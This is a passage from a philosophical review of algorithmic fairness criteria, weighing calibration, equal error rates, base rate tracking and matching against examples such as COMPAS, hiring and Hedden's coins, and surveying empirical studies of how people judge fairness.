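Hedden uses "fair" to mean that the predictor isn't unfair to anyone because of their group. A person's room doesn't cause or explain their score, and it has nothing to do with which coin they hold. The conclusion is limited, since unequal error rates could still be evidence of another problem, such as a predictor that relies on group membership. The first premise is a definition and the third is arithmetic, so critics have to dispute the second premise or the importance of the conclusion.

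### What the rooms leave out

Hedden concedes that room membership, unlike race or sex, has no history of oppression and doesn't affect how people behave, but he replies that one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks error rates must be equal between any two groups, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that they must be equal between groups with a history of mistreatment.

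Hedden also imagines taking real people, whose circumstances may be unjust, and sorting them into rooms at random. A calibrated score could again have unequal error rates without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But this example still compares rooms, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim. Defenders of that claim still need to explain why a history of injustice makes unequal errors a fault in the predictor. Hedden thinks the remedy is often to change something other than the predictor. If a congestion charge burdens poorer drivers, for instance, a city could keep the charge and cut their taxes. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that it may then be right to change or abandon a predictor that is itself fair.

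Another difference is that a coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads, while a real score depends on which facts someone has collected. Suppose room B had the same mix of coins as room A, but with labels so worn that the predictor could only sort the coins into two equal piles. If 76% of the coins in one pile and 44% in the other had a 0.75 chance of heads, and the rest had a 0.125 chance, the piles would average 0.6 and 0.4. Every figure in the last table would stay the same, and the scores would still be calibrated. But people in room B could now complain that nobody had read their labels properly.

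This supports Hedden's claim that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, since the same rates occur in an innocent case and a questionable one. It also shows that checking calibration doesn't distinguish the two cases. To do that, an investigator would have to find out why the predictor has less information about one group and whether better information was available.

A third reply is that a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. Hedden answers that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, and that attaching prizes or penalties to the coin predictions would not make them unfair. But Hedden separates fair predictions from fair decisions, and allows that a decision-maker might justifiably use different cut-offs for different groups. Beigang's *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023) also distinguishes predictive fairness from allocative fairness.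 Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) connects equal predictive accuracy with what one ought to believe. So even if Hedden is right about predictions, a court deciding whom to jail could still have reasons to care about who bears the mistakes.

### Filbert's grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates in decisions as well. In Long's example, a teacher grades 30 papers from each of two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B:

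| | Deserve an A | Deserve a B | Given a B | Wrongly given a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

In both sections, 80% of the Bs are correct. But the teacher wrongly gives a B to 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 and 40% of those in section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in section 2, complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of their section.

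Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. Long argues that nobody can complain that a difference between groups makes the procedure unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group. Suppose the teacher graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong. The false positive rate would still be lower there, at 15%, but Filbert would now have a reason to prefer section 2.

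The grading is calibrated only for Bs, although Long calls it calibrated. An A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 and 60% of the time in section 2. Making As 90% reliable in both sections would raise the false positive rate in section 2 to about 49%, so the correction makes the example more striking.

A more serious limitation is that the teacher must ignore which section a paper comes from for Filbert to have no reason to switch. Suppose the teacher finds a paper hard to judge and leans towards the grade more common in the paper's section, as Kelley's formula would recommend. The grades could still be calibrated, but Filbert's paper would have a better chance of an A in section 1, so by Long's own test he might have a complaint. The argument therefore works for COMPAS and race, since race is not an input, but not for Phelps's employer, who pays people with the same test score differently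 depending on their group.

Long also points out that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. If officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones. Some Black defendants would then be denied money that white defendants with the same risk received.

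Equal false positive rates may seem attractive because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose a guide knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but has to turn 30 away. Giving each person the same 20% chance of exclusion is fair. But a guide who has to guess heights from stride length doesn't know who those 150 people are. If men are taller on average, the guide can equalize the chances only by using different cut-offs for men and women with the same stride.

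According to Long, a fair procedure sets its cut-off by giving proper weight to the harm of each kind of mistake. If mistakes are equally harmful in both groups, the cut-off should be the same, and the scores should be calibrated. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone with an 8. Of the defendants with that score, 40% of Black defendants would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% of white defendants. This has the same effect as openly using a lower cut-off for Black defendants.

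Long accepts that different cut-offs could be right if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. A high false positive rate can add to that damage, because more people who pose no danger are missing from the community. But the harm would then justify the different cut-offs, rather than a principle that error rates must be equal.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

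The coin example shows only that calibration passes one test, so supporters of calibration still need a positive argument for it. Hedden suggests that a score should have the same evidential value for everyone. If 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one room and a 50% chance in the other, anyone using the scores would have to interpret them differently in each room.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that this argument treats people as if they belonged to only one group. In Hu's example, people from eight equally large groups, defined by race (Black or white), age (20 or 35) and sex, all have a score of 8. The outcome is true for 80% of the people of each race and each age, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has an 80% chance of the outcome if we classify her by race or by age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70%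 if we use all three.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race doesn't establish what Emily's score means unless race is the right way to classify her. A designer can't avoid the problem by calibrating an imperfect score for every possible group, because one can always define a group of only the people the predictor gets wrong.

A supporter of calibration could claim more modestly that someone who knows only a person's score learns nothing more about the outcome from the person's race. This is true in Hu's example, but not once a judge also knows the person's sex. The outcome occurs for 90% of Black men and 95% of white men, and for 70% of Black women and 65% of white women. This problem doesn't arise with the coins because their labels state the true chances, so no other fact available before the toss would change the prediction. Hu argues that other group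 criteria face the same problem when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals, and doesn't conclude that calibration is worthless.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with a form of discrimination that must involve a "socially salient" group, such as a sex or a religion, and not people with even house numbers. If a practice involves neither hostility toward the group nor a belief that the group is inferior, it must also make the group worse off to count as unfair.

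Loi and Heitz use a film recommender as an example of unfair miscalibration. Ann and Bob gain 1 from a film they enjoy, lose 1 from a film they dislike, and get 0 if they don't watch, so they should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of enjoying. If those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, accurate scores give Ann an average gain of 0.25 per film offered. Suppose Bob's scores are 20 points too high (capped at 100%) and he doesn't know it. He will watch every film he has more than a 30% chance of enjoying, and his average gain will fall to 0.21. If the system does this to men in general, Loi and Heitz count it as discrimination.

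Equal error rates would not necessarily prevent this harm. Men might mistakenly watch films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while women might mistakenly watch films they had a 40% chance of enjoying. Even if both groups made the same number of mistakes, each mistake would leave men worse off by 0.8 on average and women by 0.2.

In Loi and Heitz's other example, a judge decides on parole using a high-risk or low-risk label, with separate cut-offs that give men and women equal error rates. Men and women with the same label reoffend at different rates, so the label isn't calibrated. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend suffer this harm equally often, so neither sex is worse off and the judge isn't discriminating.

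That conclusion depends on whom we include in the average. In the earlier example of groups C and D, the predictor had equal error rates but still wrongly flagged 100 of every 1,000 people in C and 160 in D. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note that the average harm across everyone may differ, and say there can be a moral reason to consider reoffenders separately. Their judge is therefore fair only if we have already decided to compare people with the same true outcome. A supporter of calibration could also reply that the score behind the label may be calibrated even though the label isn't.

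### Why calibration is not enough

A score can be calibrated within groups even if it ignores everything about a person except their group. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three Asian and three Hispanic people. The outcome is true for two of the Asian people and one of the Hispanic people. Each person's score is their group's base rate, two-thirds for the Asian people and one-third for the Hispanic people, so the scores are calibrated. With a cut-off of one-half, the predictor flags all the Asian people, including the one for whom the outcome is false, and misses the Hispanic person for whom it is true.

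Calibration wouldn't protect Bob either. If the recommender gave him a score of 50% for every film, the scores would be calibrated, because he would enjoy half of the films. But they wouldn't help him choose, and his average gain would be 0, compared with Ann's 0.25. Long likewise notes that people can object to a calibrated procedure because it is needlessly inaccurate or because someone chose it to disadvantage them.

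Hedden also thinks calibration is probably not sufficient, and suggests that fairness might also require a predictor to ignore group membership and its proxies. But this requirement can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. If both requirements can't be met, Hedden would keep calibration and allow the predictor to use group membership. The U.S. Supreme Court made the opposite choice about pensions in *Manhart*, where using sex also improved the prediction.

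### Base rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which came up earlier as a weaker condition than calibration, as a requirement of fairness in its own right. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines it this way:

difference in average score = difference in base rate

The idea is that a predictor should treat groups differently only as much as they really differ. Eva divides this into two requirements, that the scores not exaggerate the difference between the groups and that they not understate it. For example, predicting that women reoffend about as often as men would be unfair to women if they actually reoffend much less.

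Eva's case against calibration concerns car insurance. The table gives the true chance of an accident for four equally large groups of drivers and the score that each group receives:

| | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

At a score of 5%, old drivers are safer than young ones, and at a score of 10% they are more dangerous, so the scores aren't calibrated by age. But young and old drivers have the same average risk (3.75%) and the same average score (7.5%). Eva considers the scores fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu answers that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. The objection is convincing if we owe fairness to individuals, since the offsetting benefit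 goes to other old drivers.

Any calibrated score tracks base rates, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. The predictor in Hedden's coin example therefore satisfies base rate tracking as well as calibration, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms. But base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. Adding one-sixth to everyone's score in Stewart and colleagues' example changes the averages to five-sixths and one-half. These still differ by one-third, but the scores are no longer calibrated. Even shuffling the scores at random within each group would leave the averages unchanged, so base rate tracking is no better than calibration at ruling out uninformative scores.

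Equalized odds here means that the average score of true cases is the same in every group, and so is the average score of everyone else. Base rate tracking is a weaker requirement than calibration, but Stewart and colleagues prove that it is still incompatible with equalized odds unless the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect. The reason is the one given earlier for Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, whose proof also works with base rate tracking in place of calibration.

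Eva also suggests comparing ratios instead of differences, which requires the average score divided by the base rate to be the same in each group. Stewart and colleagues state that the same impossibility holds for this version but omit the proof, and there is an exception. Suppose a predictor gives a score of 1 to 80% of the true cases in both C and D, and 0 to everyone else. The average scores are 0.4 and 0.16, which are both 80% of the base rate. The predictor also satisfies equalized odds, even though it misses a fifth of the true cases. For yes/no predictions, the ratio version is the same as Miconi's equal harshness, and Miconi avoids this exception by assuming that both kinds of error occur.

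Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way. They show that their criterion, Spanning, follows from calibration but can hold alongside equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

*Reevaluating COMPAS* finds that COMPAS, the disputed risk score, departs significantly from base rate tracking. ProPublica's counts show the same if higher-risk labels are scored as 1 and low-risk labels as 0. By this measure, COMPAS exaggerates the difference between Black and white defendants, whose average scores differ by 24 percentage points while their base rates differ by only 12. It understates the difference between men and women, whose base rates also differ by about 12 points but whose average scores differ by less than 5.

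But the labels are not probabilities, so the result depends on which numbers we assign to them. If we use the rearrest rate for each label among Black and white defendants combined (62% and 32%), the racial gap in average scores shrinks to 7 points. COMPAS then understates the difference in rearrest rates between the races.

### Comparing matched people

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, keeps the criteria of equal error rates and equal predictive values but applies them to matched groups. Matching, a method from causal inference, selects people from each group so that the selected groups have similar relevant characteristics. Beigang argues that this resolves the conflict between the two criteria.

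Suppose that previous convictions are the only relevant characteristic, and that 60% of people with a conviction and 10% of people without one reoffend, whatever their group. In C, 800 of 1,000 people have a conviction, and in D, 200 of 1,000 do. This gives the familiar base rates of 50% and 20%. A predictor flags everyone with a conviction:

| | All of C | All of D | Matched, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
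| People with a conviction | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| People without a conviction | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The conflict disappears because matching has made the base rates equal. The conflict would return if people with the same record still reoffended at different rates in C and D. In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues describe Beigang's claim more cautiously, as a prediction that matching will reduce the tradeoff.

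Matching also needs enough similar people in both groups. In the example, it leaves out 1,200 of the 2,000 people. In Hedden's coin example, it would leave out everybody, because nobody in room A has the same kind of coin as anyone in room B.

The matched figures show that the predictor treats people with the same record alike. But in the full groups, someone who would not reoffend is still more than six times as likely to be flagged in C as in D. Whether we may set that difference aside depends on whether convictions are a legitimate reason for it. If police arrest people in C more readily for the same conduct, matching on convictions would hide the effect of that policing, just as adjusting for "furtive movements" hid part of the racial disparity in New York frisks.

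## Which reading matches the ordinary idea of discrimination

In the ordinary sense, to discriminate is to treat people differently because of their group when they are alike in the respects that matter. When an employer chooses staff, what matters is presumably how well each person would do the job. The employer can't observe that in advance, only evidence of it. The two senses of "unbiased" differ over whether "alike" should mean equally good at the job or equally promising on the evidence.

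### Equally good candidates

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, V and W. It makes these decisions:

| | Hired | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, good at the job | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| V, poor at the job | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| W, good at the job | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| W, poor at the job | 120 | 680 | 800 |

A customer who sees only the company's staff notices that 46% of those from W are poor at the job, compared with 23% of those from V, and concludes that the company has a lower standard for W. An association of applicants from W finds that the company rejected 30% of the good candidates from W, compared with 15% of those from V, and concludes that the company is harder on W.

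The argument for the association's view is that discrimination happens to candidates, and a candidate cares about how much being good at the job improves the chance of getting it. The customer's figure doesn't measure this, because it also depends on who applied. If the company had treated W exactly as it did V, hiring 85% of the good candidates and 25% of the poor ones, 54% of its staff from W would have been poor at the job. The customer would then have been even more convinced that candidates from W had an easier time.

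Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we already think about ordinary hiring this way. Researchers often test for bias with audit studies, sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names and comparing the replies. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Of these, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, whatever their sex.

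The committee deems 194 men qualified and is right about 162 of them (84%). It deems 66 women qualified and is right about only 18 (27%). A verdict of "qualified" is therefore much more reliable for men than for women, but an audit study would find no bias. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that many people would see nothing unfair to men here. If the committee gave every man extra points for being male, its verdicts could still be more reliable for men than for women. Anyone who thinks fairness requires equal reliability would have to say that men still had a complaint, even though the procedure now favoured them.

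If calibration isn't a requirement of fairness in hiring, it is hard to see why it should be one in sentencing, where Northpointe used it to defend COMPAS. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences, such as that a computer produces the risk score, that a sentence is a harm rather than a benefit, and that the state makes the decision. None seems to explain why calibration would matter in court but not in hiring. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that this is inconclusive and puts the burden of proof on those who think the two cases differ.

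The example also counts against Hedden's remark that a lack of calibration seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. This committee ignores sex, and would have to start considering it to make its verdicts equally reliable for men and women.

But the committee in the example both ignores sex and has equal error rates, and either can be true without the other. An audit study tests only whether decisions depend on group membership. A company that ignored group membership could pass an audit and still reject good candidates from W twice as often as good candidates from V. Our reaction to the committee is therefore better evidence that people object to using group membership than that they want equal error rates.

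Lippert-Rasmussen also uses Long's argument about Filbert's grade to argue against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected has no reason to wish he were a woman, because his chance of being accepted by mistake would still be 10%. This is correct, but by the same reasoning any procedure that ignores group membership would be fair, so the argument can't help us choose between the two readings. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is necessary for fairness, but remains open in principle to adjusting risk scores by race to equalize error rates, an adjustment that would itself fail an audit study.

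### Equally strong evidence

The opposing argument is that a decision-maker can act only on evidence. Nobody at the company knew which 60 of the candidates it rejected from W were good. If the company treated candidates the same when the evidence of their merit was equally strong, it did all that anyone could ask of it at the time.

The company's figures are compatible with this. Suppose its interviews and tests sort candidates into four levels, each of which implies the same chance of being good for both groups:

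| Chance of being good | V | W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 20 | Hire |
| 50% | 250 | 240 | Hire |
| 25% | 300 | 240 | Reject |
| 0% | 150 | 500 | Reject |

These numbers give exactly the counts in the first table. The company hired everyone with at least a 50% chance and nobody else, so no rejected candidate from W would have been hired if they had belonged to V. Good candidates from W were rejected more often because fewer of them had strong evidence in their favour.

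To reject only 15% of the good candidates from W, the company would have to hire 30 more good candidates from that group. It can't tell which candidates are good, so it would have to hire about 120 of the 240 people from W with a 25% chance of being good, while rejecting all 300 people from V with the same chance. It could instead raise the rejection rate for good candidates from V to 30% by rejecting 150 of the 250 who have a 50% chance, while hiring everyone from W with that chance. Either way, two people with the same evidence would get different answers because of their group, which seems to be discrimination in the ordinary sense.

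This is a strong defence of the decision, but it takes the evidence as given. The company's methods identified 300 people from V as certain to be good and only 20 from W. As in Dorst and Salow's example of graduate admissions, good candidates from W could object that the company should have found out more about them. "Equal evidence" is also less definite than it sounds because each person belongs to many groups, as Hu points out.

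A person can accept the defence and still think a good candidate from W has suffered something worth correcting. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull count a disparity between equally risky defendants as discrimination even when judges make the best use of what they know. Whether to call it that depends on whether the word describes a fault in the decision-maker or a disadvantage to the person judged.

### Hellman on belief and action

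In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman tries to reconcile the two readings by applying them to different questions. Comparing people with the same score helps a decision-maker know what to believe about them. Error rates bear on what to do, because the right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Hellman's examples, a woman finds a bat in the house where her baby lives. The doctor thinks the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that one man punched another, which is enough to hold him liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime.

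On this view, fair treatment requires a decision-maker to give false positives and false negatives the same relative weight in every group. Hellman proposes checking this with the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). The tool appears to treat missing a future offender as the worse mistake for Black defendants, and wrongly flagging someone as the worse mistake for white defendants.

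Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, we would expect a very different balance of mistakes than if they arrested only people they had strong reason to suspect, even if the standard of proof were the same in both cases. The company also used one standard for everybody, yet its ratio is 1.7 for V and 0.5 for W if hiring a poor candidate counts as a false positive.

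Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, especially when one group has suffered past mistreatment, rather than as unfair in themselves. The data may be wrong, as arrest records may be, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice that the decision would compound. Suppose that people who were abused as children reoffend more often. A parole board that counted the abuse against them would be using accurate information, but it would also be harming them further because they were abused.

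Hellman suggests that officials could make mistakes less harmful, for instance by offering services to people with high scores. Designers could also use race to decide which other facts the tool considers. If unstable housing predicted reoffending only among white defendants, the tool could ignore it for Black defendants. Hellman doesn't recommend separate cut-offs by race, which would be unlawful disparate treatment.

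One objection is that belief and action are harder to separate than this. A judge who detains everyone above a certain risk acts on a belief about risk, and a miscalibrated score would lead that judge to detain members of one group on weaker grounds, as in Long's example. Unequal predictive accuracy therefore also affects how people are treated. Hellman partly accepts this but says what matters is whether the inaccuracy gives people better or worse scores than they deserve.

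The ratio is also an unreliable sign that something is wrong. Different base rates can make it differ between groups when nothing else is wrong, as Hellman acknowledges, and it can be equal when the records are badly biased, as in the earlier example of groups J and K. It would also be the same for one group with error rates of 10% and 20% and another with 20% and 40%, even though the second group's rates are twice as high. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that we have any reason to avoid compounding injustice beyond our other reasons to help people whom someone has wronged.

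*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead matches the fairness measure to the type of decision. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This is a sensible guide to which mistakes are most harmful. But the claim that equal false positive rates matter for due process is doubtful as a description of the law. In *Loomis*, a due process case, the court knew of the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates and required only a warning to judges.

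### What survey participants chose

If philosophers can't agree on what counts as discrimination, we can ask how other people use the word. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred people considered predictions of crime, and another hundred considered predictions of skin cancer. In each test, they saw ten people of different races and sexes, what was true of each person, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted. They then chose the more discriminatory algorithm. A program selected up to 20 tests for each participant to find out which of four criteria best explained their choices:

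| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares flagged in each group | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal shares of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The third criterion compares people across groups who have the same actual outcome, while the fourth compares those who received the same prediction. Hardly anyone's choices matched either criterion. Most people seemed to object when an algorithm flagged one group more often than another, whether or not the flags were correct. The researchers had expected most answers about crime to fit equal error rates.

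The result may partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since counting flags is much easier than working out error rates for several groups in one's head. Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version that showed participants the disparities. Equal shares still matched the answers of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The main samples were also young and 74% liberal, although liberals and conservatives answered similarly.

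Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, reached a different result with 502 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant compared two models for deciding on bail. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants, but was 79% accurate for one race and 53% accurate for the other. The other model was 61% accurate for both, but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one race and 24% of the other. Between 54% and 57% of participants preferred equal false positive rates, depending on which race was worse off, 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure.

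Harrison and colleagues suggest that this preference may help explain the anger about COMPAS, which they describe as giving up equal false positive rates to equalize accuracy. But accuracy here means the share of all predictions that are correct, whereas Northpointe's main defence was that its labels were equally reliable for both races. The participants never had to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values. The wording may also have influenced their answers, since "mistakenly denied bail" describes a wrong to a person and "accuracy" doesn't.

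Participants' preferences were weaker when the choice was between equal false positive rates and equal chances of bail. In nine of the twelve versions of the experiment, participants showed no statistically significant preference, and at least 24% favoured each side.

Participants also distinguished between "unbiased" and "fair". About 39% described at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. One participant thought a model was unbiased because it made the same mistakes with both races, but only somewhat fair because its 35% rate of wrongful denials was high. A person harmed by a careless procedure can still object to it even if it treats groups equally.

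In *EARN Fairness* (2024), people chose among criteria for loan decisions and explained their reasons. Some wanted to compare only well-qualified applicants, which resembles Cole's rule for college admissions. One participant refused to compare unqualified applicants, saying "I will not consider the fairness among bad people." Another objected to leaving anyone out, because "all the people are important". There is therefore some support among ordinary people both for Cole's rule and for Petersen and Novick's complaint that it has a mirror image for unqualified applicants.

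### Stakes, race and causes

People care more about overall accuracy when mistakes are more serious. Srivastava and colleagues offered participants a choice between three algorithms. The first was 99% accurate for men and 89% for women, the second was 92% accurate for men and 90% for women, and the third was 86% accurate for both. Participants gave more weight to overall accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and more for jail time than for the amount of bail. The first algorithm is more accurate for women than the third, so choosing it over the third isn't necessarily a choice against women. The study doesn't bear directly on the two readings, because participants compared only accuracy.

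People's views of fairness may depend on which race is worse off. When white defendants were worse off, participants in Harrison and colleagues' experiment preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail by 47% to 16%. When Black defendants were worse off, there was no clear preference. About 81% thought it fair for a model that ignored race to grant bail to more Black defendants than white ones, but opinion was less favourable when white defendants got bail more often. However, the overall differences between the two versions of the experiment were not statistically significant.

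Harrison and colleagues also describe an experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which a loan officer divided $50,000 between two people. Participants thought it fairer to give all the money to whoever had the higher repayment rate than to split it equally, but only when that person was Black. In other research they describe, support for using race in bail predictions rose from 17% to 42% when people learned that it improved accuracy. So even the objection to using group membership, which seemed to explain our reaction to the hiring committee, depends partly on the consequences.

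People's judgments of fairness also seem to depend on the cause of a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, about software that predicts cancer in two races. Participants learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, and how much data there was for each. They then rated three versions of a combined system. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the models' accuracies differed, for example 88% and 78%, they tended to think it fairest to keep that difference.

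Support for keeping the difference was clearer when the race with less data had the more accurate model. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, no option was significantly ahead. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a difference more readily when it comes from the difficulty of the task than when it comes from unequal data.

This is only indirect evidence about base rates, because the study used accuracy as a stand-in for them and never told participants how common cancer was in each race. Oddly, participants generally gave lower ratings to raising accuracy to 88% for both races than to leaving one race at 78%, even though the first option would have helped that race and harmed nobody. Perhaps they doubted that such a system was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point. None of these experiments told participants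 that a difference in base rates came from past injustice, as it does in Lippert-Rasmussen's example of the women who lacked experience.

### Surveys as evidence about a concept

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes Srivastava and colleagues for assuming that people judge fairness well enough for their answers to serve as a "ground truth" for testing mathematical definitions. The criticism is right if we want to know how courts or employers should act. A majority can be mistaken about justice, and people tend to rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour, according to research that Tong and colleagues cite. But how people use the word "discrimination" is the right kind of evidence for what they mean by it.

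The surveys count against the claim that one of the two readings is simply what the word means. The most direct test found almost no support for either reading, and the answers varied with how the question was asked. We also can't assume that each person has a settled criterion. When Srivastava and colleagues removed equal shares from the list and added other criteria, they could no longer confidently match most participants with any one criterion.

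The experiments also left out the evidence about each person, which the philosophical arguments depend on. Participants saw the algorithms' predictions and the actual outcomes, but they couldn't tell whether an algorithm had treated two people differently when the evidence about them was the same. A better test would show people the company's decisions about V and W, ask whether it had discriminated, and then ask again after revealing how strong the evidence was for each candidate.
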